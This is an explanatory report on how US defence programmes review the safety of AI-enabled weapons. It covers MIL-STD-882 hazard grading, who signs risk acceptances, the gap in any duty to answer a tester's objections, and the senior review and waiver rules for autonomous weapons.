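# Independent safety review in defence AI programmes: who must answer an evaluator's concerns and how dissent is escalated

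## What is an independent safety review, and who takes part in it?

An independent safety review is an examination of a system's safety by people who do not report to the office developing or buying it. Armed forces use such reviews for aircraft, missiles and ordinary software, and increasingly for systems that rely on artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. The reviewers look for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to death, injury, damage or an unintended attack. The power to keep a system out of service usually belongs not to the reviewers but to a senior officer or official, who has to weigh the danger against cost, delay and military need.

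Problems arise when an evaluator (a scientist, engineer or tester who assesses the system) finds a danger late in a project. The programme office, which develops or buys the system and is responsible for its cost and schedule, has a delivery date to meet, and a senior official must decide whether to go ahead. All of them can act in good faith and still disagree. What happens next depends on the rules about whom the evaluator must tell, whether anyone must reply, and who may proceed despite the concern.

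### Who examines safety, and when

In the United States most of the evaluators work in testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the current division of labour in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and government testers both do developmental testing, which gives designers feedback while the design can still change. Only the government does operational testing, which comes later. Typical users operate the system in realistic conditions so that officials learn whether it works for the people who will use it in war. Separate live-fire tests measure how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

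The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes a strict order of testing for aircraft. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. The study committee found no such clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI.

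Each armed service has its own test organisations, and Pentagon offices oversee them, including one with statutory powers over operational testing. But the programme office also shapes the testing, because it writes the test and evaluation master plan, which sets the thresholds a system has to meet and the decisions the tests will inform. Some programmes also have their own developmental testers.

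The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams that test AI during development, describes the set points at which officials review the results. In a large conventional programme, "Milestone B" begins detailed engineering work, and the programme must show by then that it has adequately reduced every source of risk. "Milestone C" allows limited production. A readiness review precedes operational testing, whose results inform the decision to produce at full rate. Faster routes exist for urgent needs, prototypes and software, and some can lead directly to fielding. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials.

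Within this sequence, a safety evaluator issues a "Safety Release" before service members take part in a test, and a "Safety Confirmation" to support decisions on fielding. According to the guidebook, the safety evaluator is typically the test manager. This makes some sense because nobody knows the results better, but it also means that the person vouching for safety may be responsible for keeping the test on schedule.

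Parts of this system are changing. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight as part of a drive to field weapons faster. The requirements process that the guidebook relies on ended in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

### Reporting, answering and deciding

When an evaluator finds a hazard, a rulebook can impose three different duties. The evaluator may have to report it. Someone who receives the report may have to answer, which means replying to the concern on the record, with reasons. An official may have to decide on risk acceptance, which means either signing to go ahead with the hazard still in place or refusing. People often confuse the last two duties because a signature looks like a reply.

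Suppose an evaluator reports that a target-recognition model mistakes fuel lorries for missile launchers on wet roads in one sighting out of 200. The programme office believes the true rate is one in 20,000. A general reads a one-page summary, concludes that the risk is low and signs. Nobody has explained why the office's figure is a hundred times lower than the evaluator's. Under a duty to answer, a named person would have had to give a reason in writing, for example that the test images contained far more rain than the region where the army will use the model gets. The evaluator could then have checked that claim against weather records.

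Because of the duty to answer, the general in the example would see the disagreement before deciding whether to sign, and anyone who investigated an accident later would see it too. The duty does not give the evaluator a veto, so the general could read the evaluator's rejoinder and sign anyway.

A rule may require the evaluator's report and the official's decision but not an answer to the evaluator's concerns, partly because an organisation notices when the report or decision is missing. The official has nothing to assess without a report, and the system cannot be released without a signature, but the process can continue without an answer. Another reason is the division of responsibility. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, testers are not accountable for the use of an AI system; they characterise its risks and limits so that leaders can make informed choices. On that view, the evaluator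 supplies information and has no obvious claim to a reply.

There are also better reasons for the omission, although they are weak arguments for having no duty at all. Officials who had to rebut every concern in writing would have little time for other work, and a stubborn tester could use the procedure to delay a programme, which supports limiting the duty to serious hazards. A commander may also be relying on intelligence that the tester has no clearance to see, which supports allowing classified replies.

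The gap appears in documents written specifically about AI. The National Academies committee ended its discussion of risk with questions for the Air Force to ask at every stage of a system's life. They cover who assesses each risk, how decision-makers hear about it, who may accept it or pause the work, and who is accountable if the system fails, but not who must reply to the evaluator.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, has much the same gap. It requires test teams to record issues and document unexpected behaviour, but it names nobody who has to respond (it leaves the details of reporting to other Pentagon rules). The gap also appears in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), in which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarised a white paper by American,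 Chinese, Indian and European experts. One of the 22 practices is that test plans should cover how results reach "all relevant stakeholders". Another calls for a rigorous process to identify, analyse and remedy hazards before a system goes into a new setting. That comes closest to a duty to answer, but it gives no named person the job of replying to the tester.

None of this proves that evaluators' concerns go unanswered in practice. A sensible programme manager replies to a serious concern even if no rule requires it. But the evaluator then depends on the manager's judgement, and a formal rule matters most when that judgement is poor.

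### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer's independence depends on at least four things: who appoints the reviewer, who pays for the work, who sets its scope, and who receives the report. A reviewer appointed by the programme manager may be influenced by the hope of being appointed again. One with a secure salary can still run out of money for test flights. Limits on scope are easier to overlook. For example, a reviewer may be free to say anything about the daytime trials but not be allowed to ask about operation at night. Even a frank report achieves little if its only reader is the person it criticises.

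A reviewer can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testers hold back a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. This gives the testers control over scope, because the developers cannot tune a model to examples they have not seen. But the testers depend on the programme manager for access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and for the infrastructure on which the tests run. The manager is also involved in setting up the "trusted agent" who helps to maintain the test data. A manager who was slow to provide any of this could narrow the test without interfering with the hidden dataset.

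### Why AI gives them more to disagree about

Testers of conventional weapons can rely heavily on physics. If a gun performs well at 10 kilometres and at 20, they can infer something about its performance at 15, because its behaviour changes smoothly with range. When behaviour changes abruptly, as an aircraft's does near the speed of sound, engineers know roughly where to expect the change.

For machine learning, in which a model learns from examples and nobody writes out its rules, there is usually no theory of that kind. A small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, and the failures may lie scattered through the normal operating range instead of gathering at its edges. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore describes comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It warns that standard statistical test designs, which fill in the gaps between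 test points, tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. (AI that consists of hand-written rules escapes this problem. For a tester it is just software. The Department of Defense (2025) covers autonomous systems in a companion guidebook dated that September.)

An evaluator's evidence is statistical, and people can interpret it in more than one way. Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without a dangerous error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The trials therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above roughly one in a hundred. Ruling out a rate above one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 error-free trials. A programme manager can correctly call the 300 trials a perfect score, while the evaluator can correctly warn that the system might still make a dangerous error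 once in every 150 uses.

The calculation also assumes that trials resemble field conditions, which they won't entirely. The National Academies committee said deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Its example was a model that mislabels an unfamiliar object, a trivial error unless the label informs a decision about a target. Average performance is a poor guide to such failures, because tuning a model to improve it can make the model's worst behaviour worse. A developer can truthfully report better accuracy in the same week that a tester finds a new and more serious failure. Recreating the exact input is sometimes impossible, and a busy programme office can easily set aside a failure that occurred once and that the tester can't reproduce.

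Developers retrain the model as new data come in, so the version in the field may not be the one the evaluator tested, and the evaluator's judgement has to cover more than the tested version. The National Academies committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that systems capable of lethal effects need a new operational test before any "substantive" update goes into use. It also expected the amount of testing to depend on the size of the change, with later versions usually needing less. That is reasonable, but each update starts a new argument over whether it counts as substantive.

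The evaluator may also lack the evidence to support a concern, because the maker holds it. Much of a model's behaviour depends on its training data. The Department of Defense guidebook cautions that standard contract wording on "data" may not cover training data, and that standard wording on "software" may not cover the model itself. Companies may regard both as trade secrets. In negotiations, testers can advise the programme office on how access would make tests quicker or better, but the office has to weigh that access against its price. In some cases, testers may not know that part of a system uses AI, and so may not know to ask for access. To avoid such "hidden AI", CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends contract terms that require makers to disclose which parts of a system use AI.

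The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 does not yet cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not mature. An evaluator who objects to either kind of system therefore has no agreed operational test standard in the manual to cite.

Weapons programmes have little room in their budgets and schedules for this uncertainty. GAO found that they regularly start from optimistic assumptions about how they will do in testing, and that costs rise and schedules slip when the tests turn up problems. AI needs more rounds of testing, and so probably more money and time. An official from the operational test office asked the National Academies committee, "How much testing is enough?" Another speaker argued that an AI system may sometimes perform so well that leaders will have to field it before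 they fully trust it. The committee wanted the Air Force to get AI to its users quickly and learn from them, but only after a certified team had tested it rigorously. It also wanted the Air Force to err on the side of caution until it had more experience.

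## When an American tester reports a hazard, who must answer?

A hazard in an American weapon, with or without AI, goes through a process set by the military standard MIL-STD-882. The process ends with an official's signature, and the Pentagon's rules specify how senior that official must be for each level of danger. The rules don't require anyone to reply to a tester who thinks the programme office got the level wrong.

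The edition in force is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, dated September 2023, as the current version. Local rules at an Air Force test complex, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cited MIL-STD-882E's risk levels in May 2026.

The standard predates the current use of machine learning in weapons. A speaker at a 2023 meeting of NDIA, a defence industry association, said the standard had no guidance on AI and that a revision was under way. Slides from a 2024 NDIA talk reported 62 gaps in it and six meetings scheduled to review them. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), an Army aviation webinar from DSIAC, described new policies on AI, software and rapid procurement as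 "lacking detailed guidance" at a time when the Army was losing institutional knowledge.

### From hazard to signature

The programme manager and the contractor first record each hazard in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can open. An entry must include the hazard, the accident it could cause, the assessed risk, the measures chosen to reduce it, evidence that they worked, and any decision to accept the remaining risk.

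The programme then grades the hazard on two scales, severity and probability. A "catastrophic" hazard is one that could kill or totally disable someone, do irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and losses of $1 million up to $10 million. The two lower grades cover lesser injuries and losses. The probability scale runs from "frequent" to "improbable", and a further level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot reduce a hazard to "eliminated".

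The two grades together give the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Next the programme has to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The standard ranks the methods. The best is a design without the hazard, followed by a design change that makes the accident less likely or less severe. Engineered features that interrupt an accident rank third, warning devices fourth, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last. A programme should avoid relying on that last group alone when the result could be catastrophic or critical. On a gun that shoots down drones, for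 example, a lock that blocks firing at any aircraft transmitting a friendly code would rank well above a manual instruction telling the crew to check the target twice.

An official must then accept whatever risk remains. Since March 2007, according to a 2012 NDIA talk, that acceptance has had to come before people or equipment are exposed to the hazard. The rule therefore applies to tests as well as fielding, and one system may need several acceptances over its life.

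The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, sets out who must sign to accept a risk. The programme manager accepts low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who runs buying for an armed service, or to the acquisition executive for the whole department.

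The people who will operate the weapon also have a say through a "user representative", a command or agency at a level equivalent to the official who signs. It takes part throughout and must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. At a test, the role belongs to the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the danger. That might be the testers' own command, so their organisation can have a formal say over the risks of a trial but not over the risks of fielding.

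Under the instruction, the lead systems engineer, who works for the programme manager, analyses hazards. The programme office therefore grades the hazard, and the grade determines whether anyone outside the office has to approve the risk. If the office judges a potentially fatal accident "improbable", the risk is medium, and the manager can accept it without the users' formal concurrence.

This arrangement is reasonable because the office usually knows the design best, and if every hazard went to the head of acquisition, the dangerous ones would be hard to spot among the trivial ones. But it also gives the office a stake in how each hazard is graded.

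### How the standard grades software

Probability is especially hard to establish for software. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves, but the standard rules out that approach for software because software is usually specific to one application. Programmes may not rely on severity and probability alone, and must also consider how much control the software has over the hazard. The table applies the standard's five categories of control to a counter-drone gun, where an error could kill someone.

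| Control category | Example on the gun | Minimum safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The software fires and nothing can intervene in time | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | The software fires, but an independent safety mechanism has time to stop it | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | The software gives a firing command that a person must complete, with independent backups for each hazardous condition | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth |
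| Influential | The software offers information, but the crew need not act on it to avoid an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| No safety impact | The software keeps a list of spare parts | None |

If the programme leaves the work in the top two rows unspecified or unfinished, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The manager must then document whether to pay for the work or prepare a case for accepting a high risk. This is a sensible default because the programme doesn't benefit from failing to find out how large the risk is.

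Machine learning fits the scheme badly. Because a neural network learns its behaviour from data, an engineer can read every line of its code without discovering when it will fail. A programme could finish all the required analysis, avoid the automatic "high", and still know little about the classifier. The control category is also open to argument. The programme office may count an operator's two seconds to veto a shot as an independent check, while a tester who has watched tired crews may disagree.

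### A counter-drone gun that might shoot at its own side

Suppose an army is buying a gun that uses a classifier to tell drones from crewed aircraft. The hazard is that the classifier labels a friendly helicopter a drone and the gun shoots it down. People could die, so everyone agrees the severity is catastrophic. The programme office grades the probability as "remote", which makes the risk serious, but the tester grades it as "occasional", which makes the risk high.

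They first have to agree on a unit. The Department of Defense standard describes the likelihood of an accident over the life of one item, here a single gun, or across the whole fleet. A test instead measures the rate of errors per sighting. In the standard's main text, "improbable" generally means less than one in a million, and example figures for the other levels appear only in an optional appendix. Each programme must document the definitions it uses. Suppose this programme sets the boundary between "remote" and "occasional" at one accident per 1,000 gun lifetimes.

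The classifier now goes through 1,000 independent trials with friendly aircraft and makes no mistakes. By the calculation used earlier for 300 clean trials, this rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 0.3% per sighting.

To turn that into a grade, the parties need to know how many friendly aircraft a gun will encounter in its lifetime. If it encounters one, and every error leads to a shoot-down, the upper bound on the chance of an accident is 0.3%, three times the boundary. If it encounters 100, the upper bound is about 26%, and it is still about 3% if the crew catch nine errors in ten.

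The programme office can fairly reply that an upper bound is not an estimate, but the test result is compatible with a medium, serious or high risk. A classifier that erred once in ten million sightings would almost certainly complete the test without an error. One that erred once in 1,000 sightings would also do so more than a third of the time, yet roughly one gun in ten using it would have an accident over 100 encounters. To settle the matter by testing alone, the office would need about 300,000 trials without an error, again assuming 100 encounters per gun and no help from the crew.

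When there is too little data to calculate a probability, the standard uses verbal definitions, which can support either side. For a single item, "occasional" means "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". That is an odd description of a gun that has just passed 1,000 trials, which helps the programme office. For a fleet, it means that the accident "will occur several times". This helps the tester, because a fleet of 500 guns could have dozens of accidents if the true error rate were one in 1,000.

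The tester has a good objection if the evidence fails to support the lower grade, even without proof that the gun is dangerous. But if the office's grade stands, a programme executive officer signs, and the service's acquisition executive doesn't have to. The users' representative must concur either way, though a lower-level representative can do so if the risk is only "serious".

### Does anyone have to reply to the tester?

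The tester writes to the programme office, sets out the calculation and asks it to raise the grade. Several rules apply to the letter, but none requires a reply.

The tracking system must record risk assessments and acceptances, but it doesn't have to record a disputed grade or the reason for rejecting one. One task in the standard calls for a hazard management log and the name of the person acting on each hazard, but it binds only contractors whose contracts include it.

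Under the standard, a known hazard "determined to have a higher risk level" needs a new signed acceptance. The standard doesn't specify whose determination counts, but the lead systems engineer does the analysis for the programme manager. If both reject the tester's figure, the programme can treat the old risk level and signature as valid.

The users' representative is the tester's most promising ally because it can withhold concurrence, but it has no duty to consult the tester and may badly want the gun. A unit under daily drone attack could reasonably prefer a risky weapon to none, but it would choose better if it knew the probability was disputed.

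The Department of Defense instruction also provides for independent technical risk assessments of certain programmes before major decisions. The team should come from outside the programme office and its chain of command. Its leader goes through the findings with the programme manager, who has to give the team access but doesn't have to answer the findings in writing. The organisations involved keep the underlying analysis in case Congress asks for it. Senior leaders, programme managers and programme executive officers can ask the Pentagon's research and engineering office for other assessments, but the instruction does not give testers that right.

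Programme managers must report on risks at technical reviews, and fielding decisions must address all serious and high risks. A tester who attends can raise concerns, but a slide showing the agreed grade and signature date would satisfy the rule.

The closest thing to a duty to answer is the requirement that a named manager document their choice when software safety work is incomplete. That requirement does not cover the tester's complaint, which is about what the completed work means.

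Two changes would close most of the gap. The tracking system could include any disputed grade with the programme office's reasons for rejecting it, which would add only a few paragraphs per dispute. The higher of the two grades could also determine who signs, although one very cautious tester could then send dozens of hazards to the acquisition executive.

### Safety boards outside the programme

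The manager of a major programme must keep a summary of its safety risks that includes "required external safety reviews, approvals, and certifications". Programmes on faster routes may tailor the document. The armed services have weapon safety boards for these reviews, including the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board.

A board of specialists that doesn't answer to the programme manager is well placed to ask why the office rejected the tester's calculation, but it can ask only if it learns of the disagreement, which the file need not mention. The instruction's system safety rules contain no procedure for disputes between a board and a programme, leaving these to the services' own rules. For a counter-drone gun, a 2026 ban on repeated safety reviews may leave fewer chances to raise the disagreement.

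### What changed in 2026

The Air Force turned its programme executive officers, who accept serious risks, into portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). The Air Force's guide to the acquisition process treats the two titles as synonymous until the relevant policies change. The portfolio executive probably now accepts serious risks, since the 2020 instruction refers to the "program executive officer-level" and the new post is at that level. This is an inference, because the Air Force's guide cannot amend a Pentagon-wide instruction. High risks would stay with the acquisition executive.

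The new executives' incentives may matter more than their title. GovWin's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*, a vendor's analysis of the reforms, describes portfolio scorecards that mainly measure the time from an agreed need to a working capability. It also describes plans to delegate more programme decisions to the services and their portfolio executives, and to cut documentation to the minimum that statute requires. If those plans are carried out as described, an official judged largely on speed will decide whether to accept a serious risk or take months to reduce it. A good executive may still choose the delay, but would get little credit for it on the scorecard.

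A separate instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, covers AI that writes software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. Such code needs the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, adds that this includes automated tests written by AI. Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, which could help an evaluator trace a fault.

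The rule would apply to the counter-drone gun if an AI assistant rewrote the code that blocks firing at friendly aircraft. It is less clear whether the rule covers retraining the classifier, which can change what the gun shoots at without changing the code. Neither Harper nor MeriTalk mentions any requirement that the person who approves a change work outside the development team or reply to a tester who objects.

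### Is AI getting in at a lower standard?

MIL-STD-882 helps a tester only if the programme applies it properly to the AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argue that military AI is not being held to the safety standards that governed earlier dangerous technologies.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no government has settled on a comparable limit for AI, and that AI companies have instead used their own methods while borrowing the language of safety engineering.

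One example is the "safety case", which engineers traditionally use to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, judged against a limit set beforehand. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set that limit, which lets the developer choose the standard it will meet. They make a similar complaint about general tests of AI ability. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, whereas a high score on puzzles doesn't show whether a model can tell a drone from a helicopter. They warn that officials could see familiar terms in the paperwork and approve a system that has never met the standard those terms imply.

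That danger is plausible and matters to the official who signs, but there is less evidence that American weapons have already been accepted at a lower standard. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon effort on generative AI that evaluated models' capabilities instead of using traditional safety analysis, and Israel's use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza despite known errors. Neither example shows an American programme grading an AI hazard under MIL-STD-882 and accepting a risk that it would have refused in a conventional weapon. The September 2026 instruction suggests the opposite, at least for code, because it requires the same review for AI's work as for a person's.

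The Department of Defense standard, MIL-STD-882, is also less firm than they suggest. They describe it as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but it defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". An acquisition executive can accept a high risk, with the users' concurrence, without breaking any rule. AI companies therefore have no fixed ceiling to lower, but they could supply weak evidence for the risk grade that determines who must sign to accept the risk.

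Advocates of faster adoption argue that the United States has to stay ahead of China, a claim that Khlaaf and Myers West call unsubstantiated. A stronger argument for adoption is that the alternative to a classifier is usually a frightened gunner, who also makes mistakes. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the yardstick because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Comparing average error rates can therefore mislead, since every gun in a fleet might share the same flaw, but a commander choosing between a classifier and a gunner still needs to know how often each fires on friendly forces.

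Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on how much risk from AI is tolerable, which they admit could take decades. A public limit would stop the counter-drone programme from deciding for itself what counts as "remote", but the tester and the programme office would still have to argue about whether 1,000 clean trials showed that the system met it.

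## Who approves autonomous weapons, and can an objection stop them?

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three of the most senior people in the Pentagon, in addition to the risk acceptances required by MIL-STD-882. This rule is in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and whose most recent public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Any of the three officials can stop a weapon by withholding approval, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review. A tester has no such power, and the directive doesn't require anyone to record or answer a tester's objection.

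### Which weapons need the senior review

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. The classification does not depend on how much AI the weapon uses. A missile fired at a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last five kilometres, but one that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific group.

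Semi-autonomous weapons and some autonomous ones are exempt from the senior review. One exemption for autonomous weapons covers those that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. Another covers those that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both apply only to operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

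The counter-drone gun from the previous section would probably be exempt if it guarded an occupied base and its crew could stop it firing. The exemption depends on how the army intends to use the gun, not on what it might hit by mistake, so the three officials would never have to hear the argument over the friendly helicopter. The exemption has a good reason, because a base under attack by 20 drones may have only seconds to respond, but friendly helicopters also land at bases. The gun would need the review if the army sent it out to hunt drones across a battlefield or let it fire unsupervised. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in such ways without approval.

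The directive calls for acquisition rules that make programmes document, both before development and before fielding, why a weapon is exempt. It doesn't specify who decides this. The armed services can ask a working group for advice, but a tester who disagrees with a claimed exemption has no right to ask and would have to persuade a service representative to do it.

A weapon that has passed the review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially enough to take it outside the original approval. Whether retraining a model counts as a substantial change is open to dispute, as it is in operational testing.

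The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that isn't a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also applies only within the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that this excludes the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

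### What the officials must verify

A weapon that the Pentagon both develops and fields goes through the review twice. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve it before formal development, which starts at Milestone B in a major programme. For the second review, before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

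That substitution matters to testers because the research under secretary, who oversees developmental testing, votes only at the first review, when there may be few results. By the time most results are in, the official in charge of acquisition has the vote instead. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees operational testing across the Pentagon, has no vote at either review.

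The officials have to verify different things each time:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations with the weapon's controls, training and doctrine confirm this |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
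| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests assess reliability in realistic conditions and show that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Before development, they must also verify that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends and, if it cannot, will break off the attack or request the operator's input.

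The directive sets no numerical limit for any of this. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. This doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything. That is sensible, but it leaves the three officials to decide what is acceptable unless someone has set a limit elsewhere. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The three officials must verify that the tests assess reliability, but the checklist gives no level the weapon must reach.

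*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS written before the 2023 revision, described the review as "incredibly rigorous". The review certainly requires senior people to consider a wide range of subjects, but whether it examines a particular technical doubt rigorously depends on whether that doubt reaches them.

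### How a tester's objection could reach them

Suppose an army is developing a drone that circles over an area looking for military radars and dives into any it finds. It chooses its own targets, so it needs the senior review. In 60 trials it dives at a civilian airport's radar three times. The developer changes the software, the drone completes 20 more trials without a mistake, and the programme office reports that the fault is fixed.

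The tester isn't convinced, because if the change had left the error rate at 5%, the drone would still complete 20 trials without an error 36% of the time (0.95^20). The tester asks for another 40 trials, since an unrepaired drone would complete all 60 without an error only about 5% of the time. The programme office refuses because the range is booked for months.

The service then submits the drone for approval. The directive lists what the officials must verify but not which test documents the service must send them. A summary reading "fault corrected, 20 successful retests" would be accurate but would give them no reason to ask about the other 40.

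The tester's best chance is the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which helps the officials with each review. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's General Counsel, its Chief Digital and AI Officer, DOT&E and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the Chairman's legal counsel. The DOT&E representative is well placed to understand the calculation and explain it to the others. DOT&E also evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for testing, but it doesn't oversee every programme. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

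The working group advises but has no vote. The Department of Defense directive doesn't require the group to report a minority view, or the officials to give reasons for approving a weapon over an objection. The Under Secretary for Policy issues guidance on carrying out the directive and could add both requirements to it. A one-page statement of unresolved test concerns, with the programme office's reply, would be enough to bring the 40 missing trials to the officials' attention.

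All three officials must approve, so if one of them hears about the airport radar and shares the tester's doubts, that official can stop the drone by refusing. The objection then has much more power than it would under MIL-STD-882.

In cases of "urgent military need", however, the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review. An official who wanted the drone could therefore request a waiver after a colleague refused to approve it. The directive doesn't define urgent military need or require the request to mention the objection. A waiver doesn't remove the services' separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

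The Deputy Secretary also has a stake in the outcome. The Pentagon office that oversees the development, buying and fielding of uncrewed and autonomous systems has reported directly to the Deputy Secretary since the summer of 2026, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). This isn't improper, because a deputy secretary supervises much of the department, but it means a tester can't count on the waiver decision as an independent check on that office.

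### What is known about its use

Very little is publicly known about how the senior review works in practice. According to an unconfirmed account from 2019, no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) described the process as obscure when the revised directive came out. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

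It is therefore hard to judge whether the review stops dangerous weapons. If few weapons have gone through it, programmes may be abandoning bad ideas early or designing weapons to fit the exemptions, or few such weapons may have reached formal development. Each explanation would mean something different for a tester, and only the Pentagon's files could show which is right.

Congress gets more information than the public. Under three recent laws listed by the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. It must also send them a report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. These notices partly meet Human Rights Watch's 2023 request for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. But the Pentagon could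 tell Congress that the Deputy Secretary had waived the review of the radar-hunting drone without mentioning the airport.

### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program studies drone footage and gives an officer a list of 60 suspected missile launchers. The officer approves the list and aircraft bomb the sites. If the program isn't part of a weapon system, the directive doesn't apply to it, so the senior review isn't required. If it is built into a weapon, the weapon is semi-autonomous and also doesn't need the review as long as the operator still chooses the targets, because the definition expressly allows software to find, identify and prioritise them.

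A wrong label can kill people in either case. An officer with an hour to check 60 sites has a minute for each, and may have no evidence except the footage that misled the software. The definition depends on whether the operator makes the decision, regardless of whether they have enough time or information to disagree with the machine. Weapons covered by the directive must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". But an American government paper from 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

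There are reasons to keep such software out of the senior review. A military headquarters uses maps, translation tools and databases to choose targets, and three senior officials can't review every update to all of them. An operator with time and a second source of evidence is also a safeguard. A narrower rule could require senior review if operators approve nearly all of the software's recommendations without opening the underlying evidence. Testers could measure this in an exercise.

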